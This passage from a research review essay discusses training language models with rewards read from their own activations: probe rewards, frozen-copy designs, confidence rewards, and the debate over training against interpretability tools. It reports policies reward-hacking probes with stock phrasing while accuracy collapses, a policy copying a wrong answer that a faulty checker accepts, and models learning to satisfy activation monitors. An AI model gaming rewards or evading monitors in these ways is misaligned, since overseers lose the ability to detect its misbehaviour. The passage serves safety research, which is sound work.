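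Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed either. The largest change was a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, and the other nine benchmarks moved by a point or less. But some of these tests may have measured the model's ability poorly. The original Gemma scored only 23.3% on MATH in this setup, compared with 83.8% in Google's report. Prasad and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring. If the setup misses most correct answers, it could also hide a loss of ability.

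Inserted interventions have a clearer side effect. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer, the policy first corrected a detail about a Supreme Court case and later wrote that it did not know the case at all. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

### Reading a frozen copy

During training, the probes never use the policy's own activations. The training program runs the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and gives the resulting hidden states to the probes. If y is the text, H_base the frozen model's hidden states and H_θ those of a policy with weights θ, the two designs compute

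$$r_{\text{frozen}}(y) = g\big(H_{\text{base}}(y)\big), \qquad r_{\text{current}}(y) = g\big(H_{\theta}(y)\big)$$

where g is the scorer. With the frozen copy, a correction that gets a probe estimate of 0.6 at step 1 still gets 0.6 at step 300, unless the policy words it differently. With the current policy's activations, an update could change the estimate to 0.8 without changing a word.

Prasad and colleagues also emphasise that no gradient flows through the probes, but this is true of APRM and the flow-reward method too. The specific advantage of the frozen copy is that the probes don't need updating as the policy's activations change, whereas Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have to keep updating their scorers.

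However, the frozen copy receives only the policy's text, so the feature reward is in practice a text reward model, made of a frozen language model and a small trained scorer. This matters little for factual claims, because a claim about Babe Ruth is true or false however the policy arrived at it. It would matter more for APRM, since Han and colleagues want to reward the computation behind the answer. The frozen copy also can't learn new facts, so if the policy acquired knowledge that the original model lacked, the probes might give low scores to correct statements that rely on it.

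Even with freezing, the policy could hack the reward through the text by finding phrases that raise the probes' estimates without making an intervention more accurate. The legibility and precision checks limit this, as does a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Gemini also graded a rising share of hallucinations as fixed, which suggests that the policy was improving and not just raising the probes' estimates. Plotting those estimates against Gemini's grades throughout training would test this more directly, because hacking would make the estimates rise faster than the grades.

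### Whether the probes still work after training

Developers also use probes to monitor models after release, so a training method that made the probes less reliable would weaken that monitoring. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the objection that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades it. Prasad and colleagues tested whether their probes still worked on the trained policy's activations.

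The policy wrote 32 interventions for each flagged claim, and the reward probes were used to choose among them. The chosen interventions succeeded 55.5% of the time when the probes used hidden states from the frozen model, and 55.3% of the time when they used hidden states from the trained policy. The probes therefore remained about as useful for choosing interventions, and anyone using the system can run one model instead of two.

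The localization and classification probes also remained about as accurate after training. They caught about 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% afterwards, and false alarms rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. This is a weaker test, because the policy could raise its reward only by responding better once a claim had been flagged, not by avoiding the flag.

The test of the reward probes is more informative, but it measures only how well they choose among interventions. Their probabilities could have become less accurate without changing which intervention scored highest. Training also changed the policy very little. The average KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the original model's was below 0.02 per token, so its hidden states may not have changed much either. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could make evading the probes easier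 than learning the intended behaviour.

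## What happens when a model is trained against a reading of its own activations

The probes in the feature-reward method still worked after training, but the training changed the policy very little. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran a harsher test by training a small policy with a correctness probe as its only reward. The probe's score rose to almost 1, while the policy's accuracy fell by almost half.

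### A very accurate probe

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a number puzzle, with three or four numbers that the model had to use exactly once each. The project began with a model already trained on example solutions. A hundred steps of RLOO with a verifier raised its accuracy on a small test set from 28.6% to 53.5%.

The linear probe reads the hidden state in layer 16 at the marker that closes the reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 new puzzles, its AUROC was 0.904 for the original model and 0.980 for the verifier-trained one. Its AUROC within single puzzles averaged 0.927, so it was not just separating hard puzzles from easy ones. A probe on random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.562.

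The probe was very useful for choosing answers. The verifier-trained model solved 54.9% of the puzzles when it gave one answer and 67.0% when the probe picked the best of 16, a gain of 12.1 points. When the system answered only the half of the cases where the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were right. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.974, and choosing among 16 answers added 8.6 points.

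### The probe as the only reward

In the next experiment, the reward was the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct. The probe stayed fixed, but it read hidden states from a copy of the model that the researchers replaced with the latest policy each round. The verifier recorded accuracy but had no effect on training.

One run started from the verifier-trained model and the other from the original model:

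| Step | Verifier-trained start: probe score | Accuracy | Original start: probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% | 0.47 | 29.8% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2% | 0.86 | 19.0% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% | 0.96 | 21.5% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% | 0.99 | 20.3% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% | 0.99 | 16.6% |

In the first run, accuracy held up for about 30 steps, then fell, ending 25 points lower. In the second, it began falling almost immediately. The probe was trained on the verifier-trained model's rollouts, so it suited the first run better at the start.

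The project's headline figures, losses of 25 and 22 points, come from different measurements. The first policy lost 25 points during training. The second policy lost 22 points, falling from 29.0% to 7.3%, on a later test that checked the first answer in each response. On that same test, the first policy lost 31 points, falling from 55.0% to 23.6%.

The policies raised their scores by imitating the style of good solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock wording, such as "step by step", "therefore" and claims to have verified the result. Of the verifier-trained model's responses, 15% contained at least three kinds, and responses with more kinds were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). The second probe-trained policy used at least three kinds in every response, and its correlation was only 0.03. When it had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it laid out its reasoning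 neatly but answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

This explanation is convincing, although the original model may already have used some of the stock phrases. The second run started from that model, but the project compares that run's wording with the verifier-trained model's. The first policy also found a different exploit, which was to write many answers in one response.

The project also doesn't show that using hidden states caused the problem. It has no run with a text classifier trained on the same rollouts, and such a classifier could well have learned the same association between style and correctness. The experiment is therefore a clear warning about training on a fixed, learned correctness score without a verifier, and whether the score comes from hidden states or text may matter less.

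### Whether training made the probe's direction causal

A linear probe's estimate of correctness rises fastest along one direction in the space of hidden states. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether moving a hidden state in that direction would make the model more accurate. At the end of the reasoning, they added a vector in that direction to the hidden state and let the model write its answer. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length.

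| Strength of the change | Verifier-trained model: probe direction | Random direction | Probe-trained model: probe direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before training on the probe, steering along its direction worked no better than steering along a random one, so a probe can predict correctness almost perfectly without giving any control over it. After training, the probe's direction beat the random one by 8.3 points at a steering strength of 1.0. A second direction that also predicted correctness, but was not used in the reward, showed no such advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the probe's direction partly causal.

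The evidence for this is thin. With about 100 puzzles, the difference between two accuracies near 20% has a standard error of almost six points. Most of the 8.3-point gap also comes from the random vector lowering accuracy. Compared with no change, the probe's direction added only 1.6 points, and at twice the strength it did worse than the random vector. Repeating the test with many random directions and far more puzzles would settle the question.

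### Combining the probe with a verifier

Two further runs used both the probe and the verifier. In one, the reward was the probe's estimate multiplied by the verifier's score. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's estimate.

First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone, and there was no collapse. The 2.8-point gain is not significant when the analysis uses one response per puzzle (p ≈ 0.18). The product can also reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. A correct answer that the probe rates at 0.05 gets 0.05, while a wrong one rated at 0.95 gets 0.095. Giving wrong answers 0 would fix this.

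In the other run, the policy wrote eight responses to each puzzle and learned only from the four that the probe rated highest, with the verifier still supplying the reward. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which was not significant either. The number of answers per response changed more clearly, falling from 1.83 to 0.91. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer, though Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the change as learning to commit early. They also trace the repeated answers to a mismatch in how their evaluation software recognised the end of a response, so the change may matter little elsewhere.

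Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer when the policy has less "gradient access" to it. The phrase is a little misleading, because no gradient passes through the probe in any of these runs. The runs differ in how far the probe can change which responses the update favours. The presence of the verifier explains the results just as well, since the two runs that collapsed were the two without it.

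These results come from one tiny model, one kind of puzzle and one algorithm. The tests at 1.5 billion parameters covered the probe's accuracy and its use in choosing answers, but not training on its score. With a larger model, the exploit might take longer to appear or might be subtler.

A probe may also add little where a program can check the answer. In a 2026 experiment by an independent researcher, another half-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on arithmetic, using a checker with a planted fault that made it accept a particular wrong answer. The prompt contained that answer, and the policy learned to copy it within about five steps. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the output with the number in the prompt caught every case. When the checker also required written working, the policy solved the problems honestly and did not learn to disguise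 the copying. The experiment used single runs and tested detection, not rewards, but a probe reward for mathematics would also have to improve on a check that is already exact and takes little compute.

### Using a probe as a baseline

Hidden states can also help training without changing what it rewards. Policy-gradient algorithms subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the expected reward, from each rollout's reward R. If b does not depend on the rollout y, its average effect on the update is zero:

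$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero. A poor baseline makes the updates noisier, but they still point towards higher reward on average.

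The condition on b is important. Take a policy that solves a problem 25% of the time, with a single weight that controls the log-odds of success. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The average update under three baselines is:

| Baseline | Calculation | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 for every answer | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.2) × (−0.25) | 0.1875 |
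| 0.9 if correct, 0.1 if wrong | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.1) × (−0.25) | 0.0375 |

The last baseline behaves like a good correctness probe applied to the same answer that the update will reinforce. It predicts most of the reward, so subtracting it removes most of the learning signal. Yeung and Ramaswamy's proposed design avoids this by using the average of the probe's estimates for the other rollouts in the group as the baseline. They wrote the code but never ran the comparison.

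*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* did run one, with an algorithm called POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation). Its aim is to avoid sampling many rollouts for every prompt. GRPO needs a large group to estimate the expected reward well, which leaves room for fewer prompts in a batch. For B rollouts in total and m per prompt, the variance of the update is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

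where the two terms come from differences between rollouts for one prompt and differences between prompts. With the same budget and equally good baselines, going from two rollouts per prompt to eight makes the second term four times larger.

POISE samples two rollouts per prompt. For each rollout, a linear model predicts the prompt's expected reward from averaged hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. The prediction from each rollout serves as the baseline for the other. The linear model learns from recent rollouts throughout training, but only after it has supplied the baselines for the current batch.

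On 17 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, science and other areas, the average scores were:

| Policy | Before training | RLOO, 2 rollouts | DAPO, 8 rollouts | POISE, 2 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.2% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.8% | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.9% |

POISE scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the two alternatives, about as much as many of the reward methods gained over GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, however, DAPO did slightly better on both mathematics benchmarks.

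An ablation on mathematics problems confirms that the condition on b matters. Full POISE averaged 50.1% accuracy. A version that sampled one rollout per prompt and predicted the reward from the prompt alone reached 47.5%. When that version also used the rollout's own hidden states, accuracy dropped to 40.7%, because the added information came from the same answer that the baseline was used to evaluate.

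This use of hidden states leaves little room for reward hacking. A rollout gains nothing by raising the linear model's prediction, because that prediction lowers the advantage of the other rollout. But this use also prevents POISE from teaching the policy to prefer better reasoning among correct answers, which Han and colleagues want APRM to do.

### The collapse of confidence rewards

Confidence rewards also don't use a verifier, and they fail in a similar way. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the smaller of the two policies in APRM's main experiments, on DAPO-17k, the source of most of APRM's training problems. They first rewarded rollouts for agreeing with the majority answer to the same problem. Early in training, accuracy matched or beat that from training with the true answers, but it then fell while the reward kept rising.

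Their explanation is that such rewards amplify whatever the policy already prefers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let c > 1 be the factor by which a full optimisation step raises its odds. The new probability is

$$p' = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + (1-p)}$$

With p = 0.4 and c = 3, successive steps would raise p to 0.67, 0.86 and 0.95. Real updates move p in the same direction, but only part of the way. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. One test used a related confidence reward to train on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the policy's top answer was correct on only three problems. On the other 22, it increased the policy's confidence in its initial answer.

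The form of the collapse depended on the reward:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty or majority agreement | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short, since every extra token lowers the product |
| Low average uncertainty per token | Answers filled with repeated, predictable text |

Careful tuning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training on very small datasets did not collapse, because it changed the policy less broadly.

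*No Free Lunch* adds that the early gains come from correcting the model's underconfidence. A base model with an average entropy of 0.81 improved, while an instruction-tuned version with an entropy of 0.38 gained little or nothing. Once the underconfidence is gone, further training makes the model overconfident.

The Stanford probe was trained on correctness labels, so it started with far better information than a confidence reward. It still collapsed within 100 steps. The confidence rewards lasted longer at their most stable settings, but the models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. In both cases, the reward did not reflect that the answers had become wrong.

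The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts methods that use confidence alongside a verifier in a separate class. A reward can also use a known answer instead of a verifier. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning for raising the log-probability of a reference answer. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as or better than ordinary correctness rewards. The score still comes from the policy's own probabilities, but for an answer that the policy did not choose.

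### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

A collapse in accuracy is easy to notice when a verifier is available, but many AI safety researchers worry more about losing the ability to detect bad behaviour. They hope to use probes and similar tools to check whether a model is deceptive, and those checks are of little use if the model has learned to pass them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that models can learn to satisfy an activation monitor while continuing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

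Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but defends such training for a brain-like system that stores beliefs and desires separately, so that the reward changes the desires without directly altering the beliefs that the tool reads.

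Byrnes concedes that even in that system, if a bad action happens to escape the detector, the reward will make it more common. The same applies to reinforcement learning on language models. Blocking gradients through a probe removes the most direct way to defeat it, but the policy can still find an exploit by chance and have it reinforced, as happened with the stock phrases at Stanford.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. The company argues that better designs avoid this, and gives the frozen copy in its feature-reward method as an example. It calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", meaning that training should not try to block what the data strongly teaches.

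Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, gives the clearest reason why training against a probe might work. Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward, so a probe that can be fooled can still work, as long as fooling it is harder than learning the intended behaviour.

This fits both sets of results. Gemma could already retract a doubtful claim, so it could learn to make better retractions and corrections. A half-billion-parameter model could learn stock phrases much more easily than better arithmetic. But this explanation comes after the fact, and nobody has shown how to predict which route will be easier. Freezing the copy would probably not have fixed the Stanford runs either, because the policies there raised their scores by changing their text.

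Critics mainly want a detector that was never used in training. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute and reserving different, more thorough ones for testing. It admits that the idea is hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions, in which case training against one could weaken the others. The debate resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a training platform and a reproduction of the feature-reward method. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, written in response, argues that the real danger is training on every reliable monitoring method until none is left.

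Nanda would like the research to continue because the basic facts are unknown, including whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one. The Stanford project could have tested this with little extra work by training a new probe on the collapsed policies' rollouts. Its original probe was useless on those policies, giving an average score of 0.99 when most answers were wrong, but a new one might still have separated right answers from wrong ones.

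A commenter on the essay pointed out that an ordinary reward model is already a linear probe on a language model's last layer, and that training against such models has done no obvious harm to interpretability. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reward is usually computed from the reward model's own hidden states, not the policy's.

### What might protect APRM

Han and colleagues report no collapse with APRM. Four features of their experiments might explain this.

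The verifier is probably the most important safeguard, because it still supplies most of the advantage. If a style raised the APRM score but ruined the answers, the policy would lose far more advantage than it gained. A style that doesn't harm the answers could still spread, because the APRM score rewards it and the verifier doesn't penalize it.

A small β limits how much accuracy the policy can lose in exchange for a higher APRM score. Suppose a style raises a rollout's APRM score by 0.5. With β = 0.3, its advantage rises by 0.15. In a group with equal numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts, a correct answer adds 2 to the advantage relative to an incorrect one, so the style gives a net gain as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than 7.5 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the limit is 2.5 points. A small β therefore rules out a Stanford-style collapse more convincingly than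 a slow loss of accuracy.

The third feature, retraining, could help or hurt. If the policy filled its wrong answers with stock phrases, fresh labels would teach APRM to ignore those phrases. But the plotted phases suggest that retraining happens about every 50 steps, which may be too late, since the second Stanford policy lost over a third of its accuracy in 20 steps. Nanda also worries more about tools that researchers retrain regularly than about fixed ones. Each new version blocks the last exploit, so the policy may end up with hidden states that no probe can easily read. This matters less for a score of mathematical correctness than for a lie detector, unless the damage spreads to other probes.

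Finally, APRM's runs were short, covering the problems only about once. The confidence rewards with the most stable settings also looked healthy at that point, so APRM's results cannot show what would happen after several thousand steps.

Han and colleagues tested none of these features separately as a safeguard. They compared values of β, but only up to 0.5 and only in short runs with the verifier present. A more informative experiment would train for several passes at a much larger β, with and without retraining, and plot the APRM score against accuracy on new problems. If the score kept rising while accuracy fell, the small β had probably been protecting the policy.
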